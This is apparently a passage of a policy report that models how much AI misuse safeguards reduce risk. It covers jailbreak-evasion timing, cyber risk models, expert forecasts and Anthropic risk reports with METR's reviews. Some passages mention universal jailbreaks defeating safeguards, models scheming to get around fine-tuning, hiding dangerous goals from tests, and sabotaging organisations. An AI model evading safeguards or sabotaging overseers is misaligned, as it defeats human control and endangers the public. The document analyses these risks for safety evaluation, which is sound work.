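| 0.75% | $150 million | $110 million | $250 million | $160 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $160 million | $200 million | $110 million |
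| 1.5% | $300 million | $260 million | $100 million | $10 million |

The safeguards are worth their cost across the whole range, though only barely at 1.5%. The safety case fails once the success probability exceeds 0.75%. It would hold up to 0.95% if the $150 million limit applied to added risk instead of residual risk. Clymer and colleagues state their main claim both as a limit on the risk the assistant poses and as a limit on how much it increases risk, so a company that adapts their safety case should specify which limit it means.

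The results also depend on how evasion time accumulates across requests. Suppose it takes nine weeks to find a universal jailbreak, after which further requests take no extra time to evade the safeguard. The first 30 answers still take 12 weeks, so a test that stopped there would give the same result for this safeguard as for the original. But someone who persists for 36 weeks gets 27 weeks of unrestricted help and has a 2.25% chance of success instead of 0.75%. The average chance of success rises to 1.25%, and the safety benefit falls from $300 million to $150 million.

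The shifted curve can make safeguards look better than they could be. If evasion took 19 extra weeks for every week of work, the equation would give an average success probability of 0.1%, half the probability without an assistant. In practice, people would stop using the assistant. An analyst should therefore never let pₚₒₛₜ(t) fall below pₙₒₙₑ(t), which limits the safety benefit in the example to $360 million.

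### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false. Each can bias the estimate of risk:

1. **Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.** If some people do, the model leaves out their successes and the estimate is too low.
2. **The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.** The estimate is too low if the assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried.
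3. **Attempts are independent.** The estimate is too low if attackers save each other time by sharing jailbreaks.
4. **The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.** The estimate is too low if the assistant also makes successful attacks more damaging, and too high if it helps defenders.
5. **Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.** The estimate is too low if they can avoid the best-protected questions. The developer partly offsets this by letting testers start with the easiest requests, a freedom that real attackers may not have.
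6. **Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.** The estimate is too low if extra answers would speed them up.

Most of these errors make the assistant look safer than it is. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs, but it isn't always obvious which input is cautious. For example, they recommend an upper bound for Q, the number of daily requests. This is cautious when testing patches, because testers can get more answers before each update. But in the equation for the shifted curve, a higher Q means that the same progress requires more requests, each of which has to get past the safeguards. If the company in the invented example doubled Q and left pₚᵣₑ(t) unchanged, its estimate of residual risk would fall from $100 million to about $57 million.

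An assumption that is cautious in a safety case can also overstate the benefit of safeguards in an appraisal. If the company assumes 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the estimated residual risk doubles to $200 million, so the safety case is harder to make. But the estimated safety benefit also doubles, to $600 million, which makes the safeguards look more worthwhile. The company should therefore use its best estimates in the appraisal instead of copying the figures from its safety case.

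Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If the company doubled its estimates of attempts, damage and success with safeguards to be cautious, its estimate of residual risk would rise eightfold, from $100 million to $800 million, because the three are multiplied together. It might then withhold a useful assistant that was well within the limit.

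They call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally more useful than no model, but advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details. The model is also hard to apply when the harm can happen in many ways or when an attacker needs only a few answers.

### If the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether the hypothetical developer's one-month deadline for correcting a dangerous deployment is short enough if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

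The simulation starts attempts at random times and introduces a universal jailbreak on a chosen date, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People already partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate. Risk rises gradually because people need time to use the unrestricted help. In the run that Clymer and colleagues present, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response leaves two months to spare.

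The three months follow from parameters chosen for illustration and are not evidence about real attackers. With the invented example's figures, the company would have only four weeks before expected harm reached the $150 million limit. Each week of unrestricted help adds about 0.06 percentage points to a person's chance of success, beyond what they would have gained with working safeguards. After four weeks, people finishing their attempts have an average success probability of 0.75%. Even if the company restored the safeguards at that point, people would keep the progress they had made, and expected harm would stay at the limit for another eight weeks before it began to fall.

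The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, risk would cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and leave such attacks as an open problem.

### Which inputs matter most

Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs have the most influence on a result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends it for finding the variables that most affect whether risk crosses a threshold, so that companies can set intermediate limits on them. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input at a time. Halving and doubling the inputs in the invented example gives:

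| Input | Residual risk if halved or doubled | Safety benefit if halved or doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | $50 million or $200 million | $150 million or $600 million |
| Damage per success | $50 million or $200 million | $150 million or $600 million |
| Success without safeguards | $100 million either way | $100 million or $700 million |
| Success with safeguards | $50 million or $200 million | $350 million or $200 million |

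Success without safeguards has the greatest effect on the safety benefit but none on residual risk, if the company measures success with safeguards directly. In Clymer and colleagues' model, however, the company calculates the protected curve from the unprotected one, so an error in the unprotected curve affects both residual risk and the safety benefit. Doubling the unprotected curve would give a residual risk of $200 million and a safety benefit of $600 million.

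The table treats all the inputs as equally uncertain, which is unrealistic. If the company knew the number of attempts only to within a factor of ten, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 200, and residual risk would range from $10 million to $1 billion.

A limit based on a weaker assistant largely avoids this problem. The company uses the same number of attempts and the same damage to calculate both the limit and the residual risk, so errors in these figures cancel out. It only has to show that the success rate with the safeguards is below the weaker assistant's 0.75%. A dollar limit set by a regulator would not have this advantage. An appraisal doesn't have it either, because the safeguards cost $90 million however many attackers there are.

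Sensitivity analysis can also show how mitigations interact. Clymer and colleagues note that their model can represent measures that make society more resilient, for instance by reducing the damage from a successful attack. Suppose such a measure halves the damage in the invented example. Alone, it prevents $200 million of expected harm, while the safeguards alone prevent $300 million. Together they prevent $350 million and leave a residual risk of $50 million. A company that added the two separate benefits would get $500 million, counting $150 million twice.

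### Other quantitative models

Clymer and colleagues start from a test of safeguards. Other quantitative models give more detail about attacks and much less about what prevents them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from a team led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by dividing an attack into up to 14 stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

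The inputs come from historical data for a world without AI and from estimates of how AI with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change each factor. Human experts supplied these estimates for one scenario, and a language model simulating experts supplied the rest. A computer then draws random values from the estimated ranges and multiplies them, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of annual losses.

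The models gave higher expected losses with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They gave lower losses in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers suggest that these lower losses were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline and so left out some very large losses. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date. When the researchers ran the models, the best AI solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, one of the benchmarks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts that figure at about 93%.

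No single factor explained most of the increase in risk. The researchers divided the increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method for splitting a total among the factors that jointly produce it. When the factors are multiplied together, this amounts to comparing the logarithms of their increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, risk would rise eightfold, or by three doublings. The number of attackers would get one-third of the credit and the success rate two-thirds. The largest contributor varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. All four factors also contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on just one would not make the total much more certain.

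These models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities, so they do not estimate the benefit of safeguards. The researchers suggest multiplying the added risk by the probability that an attacker gets such access, but left it out because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards cut the added risk from $360 million to $60 million, which corresponds to an access probability of one in six. But a single probability poorly describes an attacker who gets every answer after weeks of delay. The models also omit any improvement in cyber defences as attacks increase.

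Another weakness is the assumption that the factors are independent. In the comments on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader objected that there would be more attacks if they became profitable, and that defenders would spend more if losses grew. The team acknowledged the limitation but said that modelling such links would require still more estimates from experts. Ignoring these links can change the result substantially. Suppose each successful attack causes $1 billion of harm, and there are equally likely to be 10 attempts with a 0.25% chance of success each or 30 with a 0.75% chance. Multiplying the averages, 20 attempts and 0.5%, gives $100 million of expected harm, but the correct figure is $125 million.

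Anterola and colleagues include safeguards but represent all of them with one number. They estimate the harm that a model would add if anyone could use it through a public interface, then multiply by a factor for more restricted forms of release. They work backwards from a limit of $1 billion a year and calculate that a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. That is a risk reduction factor of about 67, well above the cap of 10 on ordinary control systems in the process industry.

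The 1.5% is a target for auditors, not evidence that any company's safeguards achieve it. Anterola and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and acknowledge that the evidence is weakest for the effect of restricting access. The result also depends on their estimate that annual cybercrime losses without AI are $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Added harm in their model is proportional to these losses, so the permitted access would be about 7.5% at the low end of the interval and 0.75% at the high end. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical limit with the same method.

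Even when the inputs are uncertain, testers can work backwards to find what they need to demonstrate. In the invented example, the $150 million limit allows a success probability of up to 0.75%, so the safeguards have to slow attackers down by a factor of about 2.7. A red team can test this directly by measuring whether evading the safeguards adds at least 12 days to every week of work.

Both cyber models cover only the attacks their creators chose to include. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to cover hazards more systematically, using methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors using this method work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,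 2026). They then place each risk in a band and combine the results in a report card. This makes them less likely to overlook a hazard, but a risk can fall substantially and stay in the same band, as it can with other tiers.

Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how best to model AI risk. The SaferAI team points out that the first models of nuclear reactor risk were controversial too. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of severe accidents, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. The study's ranking of causes still proved useful. It had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such faults.

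## Expert estimates of how much mitigations help

Risk models rely on expert judgment for inputs that nobody can measure, such as the number of serious attempts a year. Researchers have also asked experts directly how well mitigations work. In some surveys, experts rate or rank a list of measures. In others, they estimate the probability of a disaster with and without a mitigation. Multiplying the difference by the harm the disaster would cause gives the mitigation's safety benefit.

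### Ratings of effectiveness

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts, out of 303 invited, about 27 mitigations. They rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and CBRN and other serious threats to public health. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

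Eight measures did well on both questions, and the researchers recommend these as priorities:

| Measure | Share who agreed it would work, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedures | 63–83% |
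| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Red lines set by a third party that halt development or deployment | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included third-party audits in their ten measures. Support for audits, incident reporting and risk assessments was strong across the specialist groups, but support for some other measures depended heavily on the risk. In written comments, experts generally expected safety drills to help with sudden emergencies but to be less useful against slow harms such as bias. Every respondent rated all four risks, including those outside their own field. Only about 12 of the 76 respondents were CBRN specialists, so the CBRN ratings come mostly from specialists in other fields.

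Sharing safety cases scored relatively low, and 7% of respondents considered it infeasible. However, the paper's list of measures gives it the same description as "transparent governance structures", a separate measure. If respondents saw that text, some may not have been rating safety cases.

Small differences in the table mean little. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Only six respondents worked in industry, and another 29 people started the long survey without finishing it.

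The larger problem is that each percentage in the table shows how many experts agree that a measure is effective, not how much risk they expect it to remove. Suppose all the experts agree that measure A is effective, and each expects it to remove 5% of a risk. Only 60% agree that measure B is effective, but they expect it to remove 80% of the risk, while the rest expect it to do nothing. A would score 100% and B would score 60%, although the average expected reduction would be 5% for A and 48% for B.

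Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions remove much of the doubt that an engineer using layers of protection analysis would want to investigate. Several respondents objected that a measure's effectiveness depended on these conditions, and the researchers accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures. They add that agreement is not an endorsement, because the survey did not fully consider costs.

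Most of the top-rated measures, such as audits, work indirectly, so engineers would not count them as protection layers and red teams cannot test them. Expert opinion may be the main evidence available for these measures, so numerical estimates from experts would be useful.

Later work has not supplied those numbers. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts mitigations into a taxonomy without evaluating their effectiveness, their cost or how they interact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable and who should be responsible, but did not ask which mitigations would work. It recommends a separate expert study of how effective mitigations are, to support cost-benefit decisions.

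### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI reached certain capabilities and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

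| Scenario | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the forecast by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. This reduces the risk by a factor of about three, compared with four in the invented example. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would save 850 lives a year on average, and more if some epidemics were larger.

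The 0.85-point reduction is the combined effect of three measures: companies keeping the weights of frontier models private, companies protecting those models against jailbreaks, and major economies requiring makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI company therefore can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards. The two AI measures would add only 0.1 points if screening alone would have lowered the risk to 0.5%, but would account for all 0.85 if screening alone would have had no effect.

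The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions a rise to 1.5% and then a fall to 0.4%, but the 1.1-point difference does not measure the benefit of safeguards. The 1.5% belongs to the virology test, and the 0.4% to the influenza scenario, where the forecast without safeguards was 1.25%.

The Institute's 0.3% baseline is an unconditional forecast for 2028, not the risk in a world without AI, so it already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give attackers by then. The risk that AI adds even with the safeguards is therefore probably more than the 0.1 percentage points between 0.3% and 0.4%.

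Even with the right pair of figures, the difference between two medians may differ from the reduction that a typical expert expects. Suppose three experts expect the safeguards to lower the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2% and from 5% to 0.3%. The median risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the study, but the median of the three experts' reductions is only 0.1 percentage points.

A forecast for a world with a screening law can also reflect more than the law's effect. Governments might pass such a law because they had become more serious about biosecurity in general, and experts who imagine that world may lower their forecasts partly for that reason.

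The Institute's charts show a 95% interval around each median, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the median, not how much the experts disagreed. A later Institute survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better idea of the disagreement. It asked 77 people an almost identical question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, eliminating the risk would save 5 lives a year at the lower figure and 1,000 at the higher one.

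### The Delphi method, with people and with language models

Parry and colleagues repeated their survey three months later, after respondents had seen each other's forecasts and the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The range of forecasts was much narrower the second time.

In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates, sends everyone a summary, usually with the reasons people gave, and asks for new estimates. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle or for a set number of rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and people can learn from the summaries about evidence they had overlooked.

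But people may also move towards the group just to fit in. Respondents to the repeated survey saw the trial results along with the other forecasts, so it is unclear how much of their agreement came from the new evidence. For disagreements that Delphi rounds cannot resolve, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests structured methods such as adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate the question together.

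Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method with language models in place of experts. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each a role such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. Every copy gave a probability in each round, and its prompt included a summary of the previous round. The process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

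To validate the method, the researchers compared the panel's calibration with that of human forecasters on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The panel had the better calibration score, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra information.

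Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If 40 of 100 questions resolve as "yes", someone who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Barrett and colleagues found that their panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, which can improve calibration without making forecasts more informative.

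They then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters for a safety case on cyber misuse. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. When the researchers ran the process ten times, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This consistency lets an outside reviewer rerun the process to check that a company did not choose a convenient number. But it is weak evidence of accuracy, because all 50 copies come from the same model, and a mistake in what the model learned can appear in every copy and every run. The weighting could make this worse, since it favours copies whose answers change little, whether or not those answers are right.

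The validation also used much easier questions than a safety case would. A Metaculus question has a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. One of the eight defeaters is that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and it is hard to see how anyone could check the panel's 69% estimate for that defeater. The stopping rule is also unsuitable for rare events. If experts' estimates of the probability of an epidemic ranged from 0.005% to 1%, their standard deviation would be below one percentage point, which would count as a consensus and end the process after the first round.

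### Calibration on rare events

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they rarely get that feedback on forecasts of disasters. Ten years without a major human-caused epidemic would hardly distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, because the chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that estimates for misalignment and dangerous capabilities are especially hard to calibrate because historical frequencies are lacking.

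Researchers can instead test forecasters on related questions that have quick answers. Before Hong and colleagues' results were available, Parry and colleagues asked what share of novices in each group would complete the three core laboratory tasks. These were the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
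| All respondents, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected language models to more than double the success rate. An analyst who used that estimate in a risk model would have overstated unmitigated risk, and therefore the benefit of safeguards. Superforecasters' estimates were the most accurate and virologists' the least, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

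After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered the second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents also gave forecasts for possible results of a repeat trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast was 0.7%. At a success rate of 50%, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study's influenza scenario. The forecast at a 5% success rate was 0.3%, so safeguards that removed all the extra risk would lower the forecast by 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 1 point in the second.

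Experts have, by contrast, underestimated AI's performance on written tests. Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Institute and the research organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues also note that benchmark results have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. These errors have no simple correction, because underestimating test scores makes the estimated risk too low, while overestimating practical help makes it too high.

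The o3 result also casts doubt on the conditional forecasts. In the 2025 study, the median forecast of annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it by the time of the follow-up survey, yet the median forecast there was still 0.3%. The surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But the forecast that safeguards would lower the risk to 0.4% may be no more reliable than the forecast that passing the test would raise it.

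Relying on the most accurate forecasters doesn't settle the question either. The 15 respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's population by 2050. The median was 1.5% for superforecasters and 8% for domain experts. Superforecasters' better record on short-term questions is some reason to prefer the lower figure, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to events this rare.

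Asking more experts helps less if they rely on the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 50 experts' estimates reduces the variance of the error only about as much as averaging two independent estimates. The interval around the median can be narrow even if most of the experts share the same error.

### Median or mean

When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of average can decide whether a safeguard appears worth buying. Suppose the company in the invented example asks five experts how often attempts would succeed with its assistant. They also disagree about how hard the act is without AI, so some of their answers are below the 0.2% baseline used so far. With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, their answers imply these benefits:

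| Expert | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Safety benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.01% | None |
| B | 0.09% | 0.04% | $10 million |
| C | 0.4% | 0.15% | $50 million |
| D | 1.5% | 0.5% | $200 million |
| E | 8% | 1.8% | $1,240 million |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.15% | $50 million |
| Mean | 2% | 0.5% | $300 million |

The safeguards cost $90 million a year, so they pass the appraisal only if it uses the mean rather than the median. In the safety case, the median makes the company look better. Residual risk is $30 million on the median and $100 million on the mean, so a limit of $50 million would be met only on the median. A company free to choose could use the mean to justify buying safeguards and the median to claim they were sufficient.

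The argument for the mean is that expected harm depends on how bad things would be if the most worried expert were right. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected benefit is $300 million. The median stays at $50 million even if expert E's estimate rises tenfold.

The argument for the median is that extreme answers are sometimes mistakes. If expert E wrote 8% but meant 0.8%, correcting the error would lower the mean success rate without safeguards from 2% to 0.56% and leave the median unchanged. Some analysts use the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. Here it is 0.34%, close to the median, so it also gives little weight to the possibility that expert E is right.

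The same problem affects the Institute's figures. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or more and another quarter gave between 0.3% and 1%, so the mean must have been at least about 0.33%. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean would have been at least 1.3%, over four times the median of 0.3%.

In the invented example, expert E's estimate accounts for $248 million of the $300 million mean benefit. Without it, the mean would be $65 million and the safeguards would not be worth their cost. The company should therefore find out why expert E expects 8% of attempts to succeed before choosing which average to use.

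## Developers' risk reports and outside reviews

AI companies that publish risk assessments state most of their conclusions in words, so they seldom have to choose between a median and a mean. Anthropic's ratings in 2025 and 2026 range from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". How much a reader can learn about mitigations from such a rating depends on which mitigations the company counted, what evidence it had that they work, and what it compared the result with.

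### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic wrote a trial report before its policy required one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made these assessments regular by requiring a Risk Report every three to six months. It also dropped an earlier commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole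 industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a report to describe the threats, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, and the mitigations, and to discuss how effective the mitigations are. The report must also assess the residual risk, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The policy does not require an assessment of the unmitigated risk, so a report can meet every requirement without giving readers enough information to work out the safety benefit. The policy does not require numbers either, although Anthropic (2026) says on its web page about the policy that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

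Anthropic's reports also distinguish "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. If every company offered an assistant as safe as the one in the invented example, the same 20 people would make attempts, so absolute risk would still be about $100 million a year. Marginal risk would be close to zero, because anyone without access to one assistant could use another. Both figures are different from the safeguards' benefit, which is the $300 million they prevent.

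Anthropic can cite low marginal risk as a reason to go ahead even when it considers the industry's absolute risk high. Its risk report must then compare the company's safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to approve it. Every report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

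Anthropic must seek outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, it is either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Anthropic therefore decides when its own policy requires a review, though since version 3.2 the trust can also request one.

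### Ratings and mitigations in February 2026

The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Its summary covers four threats:

| Threat | Mitigations in the summary | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
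| Automated research rapidly speeds up dangerous technology | Monitoring of research ability, assessment for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, fixes for jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, searches for widely available jailbreaks, protection of model weights | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel weapons | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

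For automated research and novel weapons, the summary lists only monitoring and assessment. Layers of protection analysis would give these no credit by themselves, because they can detect a dangerous ability but don't stop anyone from using it. Both ratings depend on Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary ability, so Anthropic would need a new argument for a more capable model. If that judgment was right, the risk was already low without the mitigations, and they had little to prevent.

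Safeguards matter most for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had a high level of knowledge in both fields. Anthropic's evidence for the classifiers came from bug bounties and other red-teaming. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in this area and had no such classifiers, so Anthropic relied mainly on training it to avoid harmful answers. The single rating in this row therefore covers one model that needed strong safeguards and another that Anthropic considered too weak to need them.

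On sabotage, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 probably has no dangerous, consistent goals and could not have hidden such goals from the company's tests. It cites monitoring and security as further protection. The report concentrates on sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. In that example, a 1% chance of sabotage would add 0.01 percentage points to the likelihood of catastrophe, and a 10% chance would add 0.1. The summary gives neither the starting likelihood nor the chance of sabotage, so readers cannot tell which of these results would count as "very low".

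Evidence for monitoring can also be narrower than it first appears. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Three days later, it amended the document to clarify that red-teamers had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. Such a test, like a test of an alarm without the operator or the valve, doesn't show how well the whole system works.

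Anthropic's policy also provides for anonymous staff reports about violations, protection from retaliation, and limits on agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns. The February summary does not include these measures among its mitigations. Most of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey agreed that whistleblower protections would work, but nobody has measured how well. Leaving these measures out is cautious when the company claims that risk is low, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to keep funding them.

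The report weighs the benefits of Anthropic's continued development and deployment of AI, but not the benefits of its mitigations. Anthropic concludes that this work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. A company with useless safeguards could pass this test if its models were too weak to do much harm.

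### METR's objections

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In its May summary of the review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its evaluations of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the answers were weak evidence.

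The lowest probability option was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, their answers would have been consistent with a 1% or a 49% chance. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could correct mistakes in only one direction and would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question.

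METR also thought the survey's title and wording could encourage reassuring answers, because staff could read in them that the survey would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and that it was asking about capabilities "we don't expect to see". After its own earlier trial of AI's effect on programmers, METR was sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

Anthropic's argument had two gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. First, Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy covered dramatic acceleration as well as full automation. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing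 that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so although it can show that the decision turned out well, it could not have supported a safety case, which has to justify a decision in advance.

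A period without major incidents after release is also better evidence about some risks than others. If a model could automate a scientific field, many users would have reason to discover and announce it, but successful sabotage might leave no visible trace. Yet in its March review of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) took into account several weeks of public use without a major incident. It agreed with the risk rating of "very low but not negligible", though it called several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without those weeks of use.

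METR published a second version of its May review that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was expected to state that one respondent never answered the question directly and that the survey assumed only "modest" software improvements. These changes would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not make the survey stronger evidence.

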